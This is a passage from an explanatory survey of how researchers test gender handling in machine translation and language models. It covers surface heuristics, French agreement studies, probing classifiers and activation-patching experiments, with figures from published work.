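Renduchintala and Williams also tested the effect of word order. They expected a sentence like "He works as an engineer" to be easier than "That engineer is my sister", because a model that writes from left to right would already have translated *he* by the time it reached the profession. They found no noticeable difference. Accuracy rose slightly when triggers appeared both before and after the profession, but those sentences also contain more triggers.

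Adjectives had a clearer effect. The model was more accurate with "The nanny is my sexy sister" than with "The nanny is my logical sister", because people associate *sexy* with women and *logical* with men. The adjective should make no difference, since *sister* shows that the nanny is a woman in both sentences. Stanovsky and colleagues used the same kind of association when they added "pretty" to professions in WinoMT.

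Errors on these sentences are good evidence that a model fails to use the cue. Correct answers don't show whether a model copied the cue's gender or worked out whom the cue refers to, because both methods give the same answer when there is only one person to describe. The models date from about 2020, and a near-perfect score from a newer one would show only that it uses the cue, which is easier than working out the reference.

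### Word order and the choice of verb

A model can also choose between two people by position. It might link a pronoun to the most recently mentioned person (recency) or to the subject of the main clause. It might also use the verb. Some verbs, when followed by *because*, lead readers to expect a particular person to be mentioned next, an effect called implicit causality. After "The analyst called the librarian because", for example, readers expect to hear about the analyst.

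People use these cues too, and implicit causality is evidence about what a sentence means. The cues become a problem when a model relies on them even when they conflict with the grammar or plain sense of the sentence.

A recency rule would score well on WinoMT. By Saunders and colleagues' count, the pronoun refers to the person mentioned second in about two thirds of the sentences. A translator that gave the pronoun's gender to the second profession and used the masculine for everyone else would therefore have an MPA of roughly 67%. Recency could thus explain a score like the 64.3% that TowerPlus, the best of the models described in the last section, had in Italian. It could not explain the model's 87.0% in Spanish, but copying the pronoun's gender onto both people could.

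In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos automatically labelled the subject, recency and implicit-causality cues in WinoMT and measured their effect on translation into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. They tested M2M-100, OPUS-MT and a version of OPUS-MT altered to reduce gender bias. Only about 10% of the WinoMT sentences contain an implicit-causality structure.

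The researchers sampled 128 translations of each sentence, rather than one, and calculated their entropy, a measure of how much they differed in meaning. They divided each sentence's entropy by the average for its *he*, *she* and *they* versions to reduce the effect of wording differences between sentences. The less certain a model is of a person's gender, the more its translations should differ.

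For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", OPUS-MT translated the mechanic as a woman in 43 of the 128 Spanish translations and 72 of the 128 Ukrainian ones, but never in Russian. With *he* or *they*, every translation in all four languages was masculine. A single translation of each sentence would not have shown that the Spanish system used the pronoun some of the time.

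Most cues had a statistically significant effect on how varied the translations were. Masculine cues generally made the translations more alike and feminine cues made them more varied, as we would expect if the models start from a masculine default and feminine evidence pulls them away from it. Adding a first name to the profession, as in "The mechanic Anne", also had an effect, even though the pronoun already settled the gender.

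This is evidence that sentence structure and word choice influence the gender of a translation, but it doesn't show which rule a model follows. The subject and recency labels take their gender from the pronoun. In the *she* version of the mechanic sentence, for instance, the subject cue is feminine because the pronoun is, so part of the effect of a "feminine subject cue" may be the effect of *she*. In addition, entropy measures how much translations vary, not which person receives the pronoun's gender. To separate the cues, researchers would need sentences in which recency points to one person and the grammar to another.

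### Sorting sentences by the rules that solve them

The best method for excluding surface rules comes from work on French language models, which predict the next word of a text and do not translate. In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) studied a kind of agreement that a model can easily get right by following surface rules. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that imitated conversation by matching patterns.

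French participles after *avoir* agree with the direct object if it comes before the verb. In *les offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("the offers that the director has accepted"), *acceptées* is feminine and plural because *offres* is. The researchers tested only agreement in number. They gave a model the sentence up to the participle and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms, much as in the forced decoding of *his* and *her*. Their 68,497 test sentences came from French books.

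They compared a Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a text word by word and carries forward a running summary. They then wrote simple rules that ignore grammar and checked how often each would give the right form. Their 2023 paper, *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, added a fifth rule and a second kind of agreement, between a verb and a subject separated by a relative clause.

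| Rule: use the number of … | Right for object and participle | Right for subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| the first noun | 69.5% | 83.7% |
| the last noun | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| the last word that shows number | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| the majority of words that show number | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| the noun before *que* (added in 2023) | 95.7% | 91.6% |

In 2021 the LSTM got 80.8% of the participles right and the Transformer 93.5%. A surface rule that gives the participle the number of the last noun beats the LSTM and comes within five points of the Transformer. Overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence that either model uses grammar.

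The researchers sorted the sentences by how many of the rules give the right answer. In *les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées*, everything is plural, so all four of the 2021 rules work. In *le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("the number of offers that the director has accepted"), the first noun, the last noun, the last word with number and the majority are all singular, so all four fail. As a control, they also scrambled the words before the participle.

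| Rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, words scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

A model that used only these four rules, singly or by majority vote, would get every sentence in the bottom row wrong. The LSTM got about two thirds of them wrong, which is worse than chance, so it must have relied heavily on surface cues. The Transformer got nearly three quarters right, but its score on these sentences fell by 41.5 points when the researchers scrambled the words, so it had been using word order.

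This reasoning excludes only the rules that someone has thought of. The rule added in 2023 solves *le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées*, which was given in 2021 as an example that no rule could solve. The rule works here because the noun before *que* is *offres*. On its own, it gets 95.7% of the participles right, slightly more than the Transformer's 94.6% in the 2023 experiments.

Adding the fifth rule reduced the set of sentences that no rule could solve from 3,149 to 987, but the Transformer was still right for 76.1% of those that remained, compared with 40.2% for the LSTM. For subject–verb agreement, the corresponding scores were 94.1% and 74.7%, on 269 sentences. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Transformer has more than twice as many parameters as the LSTM.

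Li and colleagues also tested several other explanations:

- **Familiar word combinations.** They replaced the content words with random ones of the same type, producing sentences such as "the omelettes that the professor has attached". The Transformer's accuracy in 2021 fell only from 93.5% to 92.6%.
- **A preference for the singular.** The Transformer was right for 98.9% of singular participles and 83.5% of plural ones. When the researchers turned every singular sentence into a plural one and the reverse, overall accuracy fell to 81.3%.
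- **Distance.** Accuracy fell from 95.1% when the noun and participle were three or four words apart to 83.1% when they were thirteen or fourteen apart.

The Transformer's preference for the singular resembles the masculine default in translation, and it makes the sorted scores harder to interpret. In the 2023 data, 99% of the participles that no rule could solve were plural, so the model's lower score on them may come partly from this preference and not only from the difficulty of the grammar.

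In a further experiment, they blocked the Transformer's direct access to *que* when it predicted the verb form. In grammar, *que* links the participle to the noun it agrees with, but plays no role in the agreement between the main verb and its subject. On sentences where only one of the five rules worked, blocking *que* cut accuracy on participles from 76.9% to 32.1%, but accuracy on main verbs only from 96.8% to 94.1%. The model treated two similar strings of words differently, as the grammar requires. This result alone does not exclude the rule about the noun before *que*, which also depends on *que*, so the sorted sentences remain the stronger evidence against it.

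### A version for translation

The French results show that a Transformer can learn even a rare grammatical dependency from text. Only 0.35% of the sentences in the 2023 training text contained this kind of participle agreement, and a tenth of those broke the rule. The results don't show that a translation model uses the corresponding dependency when it chooses a person's gender. To test that, we would need to sort translation sentences in the same way.

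The sentences below are invented for translation into Italian, where a male farmer is *il contadino* and a female farmer is *la contadina*. The reflexive pronoun can refer only to the farmer, so the right gender doesn't depend on world knowledge. Three of the rules use the gender of the first gendered word, the last one, or the one closest to *farmer*. The fourth always uses the masculine.

| English sentence | First | Last | Closest | Masculine | Rules that work |
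|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer who had hurt himself thanked the man. | right | right | right | right | 4 |
| The farmer who had hurt herself was tired. | right | right | right | wrong | 3 |
| The farmer who had hurt herself thanked the man. | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 |
| The man thanked the farmer who had hurt herself. | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| The man told the farmer who had hurt herself that he was sorry. | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

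Like the second sentence, most of the tests described so far contain only one gender cue, and copying it gives the right answer. If a model wrote *la contadina* as reliably for the last sentence as for the second, none of the rules in the table could explain its success. If it succeeded only on the second, its MPA would have overstated how well it follows grammar.

The masculine rule causes a problem that also arose with French plurals. It works for every male farmer, so the sentences that no rule can solve are all about women. A model could do poorly on them just because it defaults to the masculine. Researchers would have to sort the sentences by the other three rules and compare men and women within each group. They would also need both male- and female-stereotyped professions, because *farmer* is male-stereotyped and association would also lead to *il contadino*.

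Scoring could follow an older test, ContraPro, which *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) introduced to test how models translate English *it* into German. When *it* refers to a bat, for example, the German pronoun is *sie*, because *Fledermaus* is feminine. The test pairs each correct translation with copies that contain a wrong pronoun and checks whether the model gives the correct one the highest score. A gender version would compare *la contadina* with *il contadino* in otherwise identical translations, which would avoid the errors in word alignment and gender detection that affect WinoMT.

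ContraPro also records how many sentences separate the pronoun from its antecedent. *Mention Attention for Pronoun Translation* (2024) groups the test examples by that distance, because it strongly affects pronoun translation. Counting sentences is too coarse for the farmer examples, which each fit in one sentence. The French experiments counted words, and a translation test could do the same.

Researchers could also take test sentences from studies of agreement. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) tests French gender with sentences like *la robe avec le sac est très bleue* ("the dress with the bag is very blue"), where the masculine *sac* comes between the feminine *robe* and its adjective. Dresses and bags have no stereotypical gender in the way professions do, so these sentences test agreement without stereotypical associations. Comparing them with sentences about people would help to show how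 much those associations contribute to a model's choice of gender.

A low score on the hardest sentences could also mean that the English is difficult, so the test needs a standard of comparison. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (2023) infers from a translation which English expressions the system treated as the same person or thing, then compares the accuracy of those links with that of programs trained to resolve coreference. The programs did far better than the translation systems on several test sets. When a program resolves a sentence correctly and a translation model fails, the difficulty of the English is unlikely to be the cause.

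More recent work has moved from the gender of single nouns to what a reader can recover from the whole translation. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests four language models on translation into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, with a task that involves counting the people or things a text refers to. One of its sentences is "The architect thought that her day was going well." If a translation made the architect a man and kept the feminine pronoun, a reader would probably count two people instead of one. Models whose translations scored well on the usual automatic measure did not necessarily score well on the counting task.

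## Probing: where gender can be read inside the model

The tests so far have all been based on a model's translations. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, here a person's gender, from one of the model's internal representations. If the probe predicts well on sentences it hasn't seen, the representation must differ systematically between men and women. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Training their probes did not change the network.

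In the French–English test sentences, *son* is the obvious word to probe, because its form doesn't show the owner's gender. If a probe can tell from the representation of *son* whether the subject is a man or a woman, the encoder must have added that information.

### One probe, step by step

Wisniewski and colleagues built a separate probe for each word and each layer of their system. For *son* in a given layer, the procedure was:

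1. Run all 3,394 sentences through the encoder and take the 512 numbers that represent *son* at the output of that layer.
2. Label each set of numbers with the gender of the sentence's subject.
3. Pick 75% of the sentences at random for training (about 2,545) and keep the rest for testing.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training sentences.
5. Predict the gender in the test sentences and count the share of correct predictions.
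6. Repeat with 100 different random splits and average the results.

A logistic regression gives each of the 512 numbers h₁ … h₅₁₂ a weight and adds them up, with a constant b:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b

The probability that the subject is feminine is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is above one half when z is positive. Training adjusts the weights to best fit the labels. Wisniewski and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which pushes less useful weights to zero and keeps the probe simple.

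The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for every French word after the subject and for the end-of-sentence marker. For the last column, the researchers trained the probe for *son* on random labels.

| Encoder layer | *a* | *terminé* | *son* | *travail* | Full stop | End marker | *son*, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 45.3 |
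| 2 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 89.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 48.6 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 90.4 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 49.6 |
| 6 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 49.2 |

Probe accuracy on *son* rose from 80.6% in the first layer to about 90% from the fourth layer on. But the probes did almost as well on words that have no grammatical tie to the subject's gender. The participle *terminé* has the same form for men and women here, and a full stop has no gender. In the second layer, the full stop and the end marker gave better results than *son*.

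Gender was also readable in the decoder. Wisniewski and colleagues probed the first English word, *the*, which the system always got right and which never changes with gender. The probe's accuracy was 89.5% in the first decoder layer, peaked at 92.0% in the second and fell to 87.7% in the sixth. Because no English word comes before *the*, the decoder can only have obtained the gender from the French through cross-attention. A single probe for all the English words was 71.6% accurate in the first layer and 84.7% in the last. Those words include *his* and *her*, which show a gender themselves, although often the wrong one.

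### What random labels rule out

Following a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, Wisniewski and colleagues used random labels to check that their probes weren't finding patterns where none existed. The probes scored between 45% and 51% on these labels, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The control would expose some faults in the procedure, such as a test set with far more men than women, but it is a weak check on memorization. Even a probe that had memorized every training sentence could not predict random labels for new sentences, so any probe would score about 50%.

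The balance of the test set is a better safeguard. Each profession appears once in the masculine and once in the feminine, so recognizing the profession doesn't help and can even hurt. A probe that learned from *le traducteur* that translators are masculine would get *la traductrice* wrong. The high scores must therefore come from gender marking in the French subject, but neither safeguard can show how the marking reached the other words.

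### How high a probe can score

No probe can label all of these sentences correctly. *L'analyste a terminé son travail*, for example, appears twice with opposite labels. The encoder produces the same numbers both times, so the probe gives the same answer and is right only once. These sentences make up 7.9% of the set, so the highest accuracy we can expect is 100 − 7.9/2, or about 96%.

In 2022, Wisniewski and colleagues changed the French sentences to see how robust the probes' results were, and some of the changes move this ceiling. Replacing *le*, *la* and *l'* with *chaque* ("each"), which has one form for both genders, removed the only gender cue from 24.2% of the sentences. This left 32.1% of the sentences without a cue and lowered the ceiling to 100 − 32.1/2, or about 84%. Adding the adjective *français* or *française* ("French") gave every sentence a gender cue and raised the ceiling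 to 100%.

The next table gives the results for *son*, using the noun *surveillant* ("supervisor") as the example. The last column estimates the accuracy on sentences that contain a gender cue, assuming the probe is right for half of the others. For the original sentences, the estimate is (89.2 − 3.95) / 0.921 = 92.6%.

| French sentence | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Ceiling | Layer 6, sentences with a cue |
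|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Le surveillant a terminé son travail* (original) | 79.0 | 89.2 | 96 | 92.6 |
| … *a terminé son activité* | 78.6 | 89.6 | 96 | 93.0 |
| *Chaque surveillant* … | 65.7 | 70.4 | 84 | 80.0 |
| *Le surveillant français* … | 95.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7 |
| *Le surveillant qui a chanté formidablement hier* … | 68.8 | 90.5 | 96 | 94.0 |
| *Le surveillant que cette femme critiquait* … | 69.3 | 89.1 | 96 | 92.5 |
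| *Le surveillant que cet homme critiquait* … | 68.7 | 89.7 | 96 | 93.1 |
| *Chaque surveillant que cette femme critiquait* … | 65.9 | 70.0 | 84 | 79.5 |
| *Chaque surveillant que cet homme critiquait* … | 64.3 | 69.7 | 84 | 79.0 |

Wisniewski and colleagues presented the drop of about 20 points with *chaque* as a strong effect of weaker gender marking. With *son*, the drop is 18.8 points. If the probe had still been right for 92.6% of the sentences with a gender cue, it would have scored 78.9% overall. So 10.3 points of the drop come from sentences that no longer contain any information about gender, and no encoder could have avoided that loss.

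The other 8.5 points are a real loss. With *chaque*, the noun's ending is the only cue to gender, and the encoder evidently gets less information from it than from an article. This is consistent with the finished translations, in which a feminine article led to *her* far more often than a feminine noun ending did.

With *français* or *française* added, the probe was nearly perfect. Wisniewski and colleagues concluded that the encoding of gender is cumulative, with every gendered word in the subject contributing to it. Part of the gain again comes from the higher ceiling. The rest could be cumulative, or it could come from the adjective alone, since the adjective is always one of two common words, while many of the nouns are rare and split into pieces. By the sixth layer, information about gender had spread through the whole sentence, and the probes were right for 98.8% of the full stops.

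### The distractor

The sentences with *femme* and *homme* look like a hard test, because a model that mixed up the people in a sentence might let the woman who criticized the supervisor affect the representation of *son*. Accuracy in the last layer hardly changed, so Wisniewski and colleagues concluded that the later layers filter out accidental co-occurrences.

Whether that follows depends on two details of the experiment. Wisniewski and colleagues don't say whether they trained new probes on the changed sentences or reused the probes trained on the original sentences. They also don't say whether the distractor was the same in every sentence of a set.

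Suppose a probe scores sentences about men at −2 and sentences about women at +2, and adding the distractor *cette femme* raises every score by 3, to +1 and +5. The original probe would classify every subject as a woman and be right half the time. A new probe trained on the changed sentences would place its boundary between 1 and 5 and be right every time, so its accuracy would not show that the distractor had changed every representation.

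The results suggest that each set had a single distractor, since Wisniewski and colleagues report separate scores for *cette femme* and *cet homme*. If they had instead chosen the distractor to conflict with the subject each time, a new probe could have predicted the subject's gender from the distractor, even for an epicene noun after *chaque*, and would have passed the 84% ceiling. The actual scores were about 70%. With a single distractor per set and new probes, the distractor could not have misled the probes.

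The distractor also had no apparent effect in the first layer. Accuracy there fell from 79.0% to about 69% when the researchers added a relative clause, whether or not the clause contained *femme* or *homme*. By the sixth layer, accuracy had recovered in all three cases. The encoder may have filtered out irrelevant words, as the researchers think, or gender information may spread a little further with each layer until it reaches every word, even in a long sentence.

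A better test would mix *femme* and *homme* at random within one set. If the representation of *son* recorded only how many feminine words the sentence contains, the probe would be right when the subject and the distractor had the same gender and would guess when they differed, so it would score 75% (leaving epicene subjects aside). A score well above that would mean that the encoder keeps the two people's genders apart, although it might do so by position rather than grammar.

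### Accurate probes that measure something else

Even a perfect score on such a mixed set would not prove that the distractor has no influence. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof of the general point, which we can apply to the supervisor. Let T be 1 if the supervisor is a woman and 0 if he is a man, and let N be 1 if the critic is a woman and 0 if the critic is a man. Compare two probes with the scores

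s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N

The second probe gives female supervisors a score of 1 or 1.5 and male supervisors 0 or 0.5. Like the first probe, it ranks every female supervisor above every male one, and a boundary at 0.75 separates them perfectly. But unlike the first probe's score, its score changes when the critic changes.

Klein found that this happens in practice. He trained probes on the representations of two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies. In the training biographies, gender matched the usual pattern for the profession 90% of the time. He had another model change only the person's gender in the test biographies, by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In one of the two models, 65 probes were statistically as good as the best one at recognizing the profession, but changing the gender moved their scores by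 9% to 42% of the distance between surgeons and nurses.

The systematic shift mostly disappeared when gender and profession were unrelated in the training biographies. They are also unrelated in the French–English test set. But the original sentences mention only one person each, so the subject is feminine exactly when the sentence contains a feminine word for a person. A probe trained on these sentences could therefore learn to detect either property.

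Klein also tried a less demanding remedy, choosing among the probes by their accuracy on texts where profession and gender conflict. For the same model, this reduced the average shift in the surgeon–nurse score from 22% to 13%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. His experiments used general language models and edits written by an AI model, so the exact figures may not carry over to translation.

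### From a readable gender to a grammatical link

It is tempting to conclude from the probe for *son* that the French–English system resolves the possessive by syntax. The argument would run:

1. A probe predicts the subject's gender from the representation of *son*, in sentences it has not seen.
2. The representation of *son* therefore depends on the subject's gender.
3. It does so because the encoder has connected *son* with the owner of the work.
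4. The decoder uses this gender to choose between *his* and *her*.

The accuracy of about 90% establishes the first premise. The second premise holds because *son* enters the encoder as the same vector in every sentence, and only the subject varies.

An alternative to the third premise is that attention spreads the subject's gender to every word in the sentence. Wisniewski and colleagues took the result for *son* as confirmation that information flows from the profession to the possessive. It does, but it also flows to the full stop, which has no owner. If the encoder had passed the gender to *son* because it had identified the owner, we would expect the result for *son* to stand out from those for its neighbors. In the last layer, it was one point below *a* and less than four points above the full stop.

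The fourth premise is about use, and a probe has no access to what the decoder does with the representations it receives.

In a Transformer, information about gender or number doesn't have to spread through a whole sentence. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, probed a French language model for the number of a past participle, as in *les amis que j'ai rencontrés* ("the friends that I have met"), where *rencontrés* is plural because *amis* is. They trained the probes on 80% of the sentences from their earlier participle experiments and tested them on the rest.

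| Part of the sentence | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Before *amis* | 59.4% |
| From *amis* up to the participle | 94.4% |
| After the participle | 71.6% |

The score is low before *amis* because this model reads from left to right and has not yet reached the noun. The drop after the participle is more informative, because the later words do have access to *amis*. The noun's number was readable where the grammar requires it, but the representations of these later words contain much less about it. In the translation encoder, the comparable drop, from *son* to the end marker, was only about five points.

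Li and colleagues note that their result partly contradicts the one for gender, but that the two experiments deal with different information and the gender sentences follow one very simple pattern. The tasks also differ, because the participle's number is of little further use to a language model once the participle is written, while a translation decoder can use every source word until the end. Repeating the gender experiment on varied sentences would show how much of the spreading is due to the pattern.

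They also found that the information was redundant. A probe restricted to 90 of the 768 values in a representation was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 94.8% for a probe that used all of them. When they removed those 90 values, a new probe still reached 93.8%. So we can't conclude that grammatical number, or gender, is stored only in one part of a representation just because a probe relies on that part.

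### Multilingual translation models

A multilingual system can use one encoder for all its languages or a separate encoder for each. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two designs, trained on the same data in English, German, Spanish and French, with and without Russian. They also trained bilingual systems, then used each system to translate the English WinoMT sentences and probed the encoder's representations of the profession and of the word *The*.

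*The* has no gender of its own in English, so any gender in its representation must come from the rest of the sentence. Gender was easier to read from both *The* and the profession with separate encoders than with the shared encoder, which encoded it mainly in the profession. Gender was also much easier to read in the English–German system than in the other bilingual systems.

The systems in which gender was easier to read generally also translated it better. The bilingual system for German had a WinoMT accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 46.0% for Spanish and 42.2% for French. When the training data included Russian, separate encoders raised accuracy from 51.7% to 65.5% in German and from 44.8% to 57.9% in Spanish.

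These probes are harder to interpret than the French–English ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a non-linear classifier on only 1,000 sentences and describe no control with random labels. A more flexible probe can learn a distinction that the translation system doesn't make easily available. They used the same probe on every system, so the comparisons between systems are more reliable than any single score.

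Costa-jussà and colleagues also noted that all 23 professions the systems often mistranslated appear in their lists of words that the probes often got wrong. They took this as a sign that the encoder's gender information affects the translation. The overlap is weak evidence, because the sixteen lists have twenty words each, drawn from only a few dozen professions in WinoMT.

A more informative experiment could use WinoMT's sentence about the developer who argued with the designer "because she did not like the design", probing each profession's article separately. An equal effect of *she* on both articles would mean that gender information had only spread through the sentence, while an effect mostly on the developer's article would mean that the encoder had done something closer to resolving the pronoun. Costa-jussà and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

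Models may also represent gender similarly across languages. In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022), a linear probe trained on English representations in mBERT, a multilingual language model, predicted gender in English with 99.3% accuracy. Probes trained on French and Spanish reached 98.1% and 97.3% on the same English data without adjustment. A translation model with such shared representations could pass gender from one language to another with little conversion, but this is a guess because mBERT doesn't translate.

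### Present but unused

A probe can find the correct gender inside a system that still translates it wrongly. Wisniewski and colleagues found that their probe for *son* made about as many errors on feminine subjects as on masculine ones, but the translations were right about three times as often for men as for women. The encoder had therefore recorded that a person was a woman in many sentences where the system wrote *his* or no gendered pronoun.

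Li and colleagues saw something similar in their language model. In sentences where the model preferred the wrong form of the participle, the probes still identified the correct grammatical number 83.9% of the time between the noun and the participle.

The best evidence that gender that can be read inside the model does affect translation comes from speech. When a speaker says "I was born" in English, a French translation has to choose between masculine *né* and feminine *née*, and the voice may be the only clue. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) probed three systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The table gives averages over the three languages. The probe score is an F1 score averaged over men and women.

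| System | Probe score | Right gender in translation, women | Right gender in translation, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder trained on speech translation | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% |

ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T connect a speech encoder to a text translation system through an adapter, which converts the encoder's representations into the kind the translation system uses. In ZeroSwot, the probe score fell from 89.6 before the adapter to 61.4 after it, so most of the gender information was lost there.

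Across systems and languages, the probe scores almost perfectly predicted how often the translations had the right gender (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence than it may seem because the comparison uses only nine points, one for each system in each language. The languages differ little, so the points fall into three groups, and the comparison in effect ranks three systems that also differ in design and training.

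The probe recognized about 99% of the women from the encoder-decoder system's representations, yet the system used masculine forms for more than a fifth of the words referring to them. Fucci and colleagues suggest that a bias in the language sometimes overrides the evidence from the speaker's voice.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to find it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes found little about the count in the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts changed the model's answer. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those parts,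 but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

Studying a probe more closely doesn't show which features a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into the individual features of a language model's representations. The features that best matched the probe were not necessarily the ones that determined the model's behavior. To find those, the researchers had to switch features off and see whether the output changed.

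## Replacing internal representations to see which are used

A probe can find a woman's gender in the encoder's representation of *son*, but it can't show whether the decoder uses it. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they replace one representation while the system is running, leave the rest alone and see whether the translation changes. Wisniewski and colleagues did this with their French–English system in 2021, and in more detail in a 2022 article in the French journal *TAL*. Most replacements changed very little. The researchers concluded that the gender of the French subject has little effect on the choice between *his* and *her*, but other explanations fit their results at least as well.

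### Three routes to *her*

The gender of *la rédactrice* can reach *her* by the three routes described earlier: directly by cross-attention, through the English noun *writer*, or through the French *son*. Other French words may carry the gender too, since the probes could detect it even in the full stop. The English words that the decoder has already written can also make *his* more likely in general, but as long as the English noun is the same, they can't make the translation of *la rédactrice* differ from that of *le rédacteur*.

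### Direct and indirect effects

Interventions like these come from causal mediation analysis, a method for finding out how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease the drug treats. The drug then affects the disease indirectly through the aspirin, called the mediator, and directly through everything else.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to language models. After the words "The nurse said that", one model gave *he* a probability of 3.1% as the next word and *she* 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed *nurse* to *man*, the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the change in this ratio.

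To find out how much of the effect passes through one neuron (one of the numbers in a representation), the researchers ran the model under two more conditions. To measure the direct effect, they changed *nurse* to *man* but held the neuron at the value it had with *nurse*. To measure the indirect effect, they kept *nurse* but gave the neuron the value it has with *man*. They could run the same sentence under every condition, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

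Many researchers now call this technique activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes as a variant of causal mediation analysis. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains it to non-specialists, gives the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again with one representation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", that representation was enough to change the answer. If the answer stays the same, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the copied representation could have contained it too.

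In the French–English test, the cause is the change from *le rédacteur* to *la rédactrice*, the outcome is the probability of *his* or *her*, and the mediator could be the representation of *son*. The direct effect would then cover every route that doesn't pass through *son*, including the one through the English noun.

### Swapping the representation of *son*

In 2021, Wisniewski and colleagues replaced the representation of *son* at the output of the encoder and let the system translate as usual. They tried three replacements:

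- **Neutral:** the average of all the representations of *son* in the test set, half of which come from sentences about women.
- **Masculine:** the representation of *son* from *le facteur a terminé son travail* ("the postman has finished his work").
- **Feminine:** the representation of *son* from *la pharmacienne a terminé son travail* ("the pharmacist has finished her work").

The researchers chose the postman and the pharmacist because both the article and the noun show gender, and because the system translated both sentences correctly. The table gives the results for the whole test set.

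| Representation of *son* | *her* | *his* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| Neutral | 13.2% | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Masculine | 13.8% | 57.0% | 29.2% |
| Feminine | 17.3% | 56.8% | 25.9% |

The researchers had expected a larger effect. They concluded that little information travels through *son*, even though the probes could read the gender there.

The unaltered system wrote *her* in 26.3% of its translations of feminine sentences and, we estimate, in about 0.5% of its translations of masculine ones. If the choice depended entirely on *son*, the feminine replacement would have raised the share of *her* to about 26% in both groups, and the masculine replacement would have lowered it to almost zero. The feminine replacement produced about 30% of that rise, or some 130 extra sentences with *her*, while the masculine replacement did not lower the share.

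This asymmetry would make sense if feminine evidence from any one source could lead to *her*. A feminine *son* could then add some cases of *her*, while a masculine *son* would remove none, because the article and noun of a feminine subject would still be feminine. But the published figures don't show whether the extra cases of *her* were in sentences about men or women. The feminine replacement also came from a single sentence about a pharmacist, so its effect may depend partly on that profession.

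Almost all of the increase in *her* came from translations that had contained neither pronoun, while the share of *his* barely changed. Counting finished translations can't show whether *his* had become less likely but remained the most likely choice.

### Two measures based on probabilities

In their 2022 article, Wisniewski and colleagues therefore used forced decoding. They calculated two measures for each French context *u* from the probabilities of *his* and *her*.

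The first, b(u), is for sentences like *L'analyste a terminé son travail*, where the French doesn't show gender:

b(u) = 1 − 2 × P(his) / [P(his) + P(her)]

The value of b is 0 when the two pronouns are equally likely, close to −1 when *his* is much more likely, and close to 1 when *her* is. When neither the article nor the noun showed gender, the average probabilities were 0.485 for *his* and 0.074 for *her*, which gives 1 − 0.970/0.559 = −0.74. Almost all individual sentences had a value below −0.75. The few with positive values included those with *aide* ("helper") and *interprète* ("interpreter"). *Flux d'informations dans les systèmes encodeur-décodeur* (Zhu, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2022) defines b with the opposite sign, so a value near 1 there means a preference for *his*.

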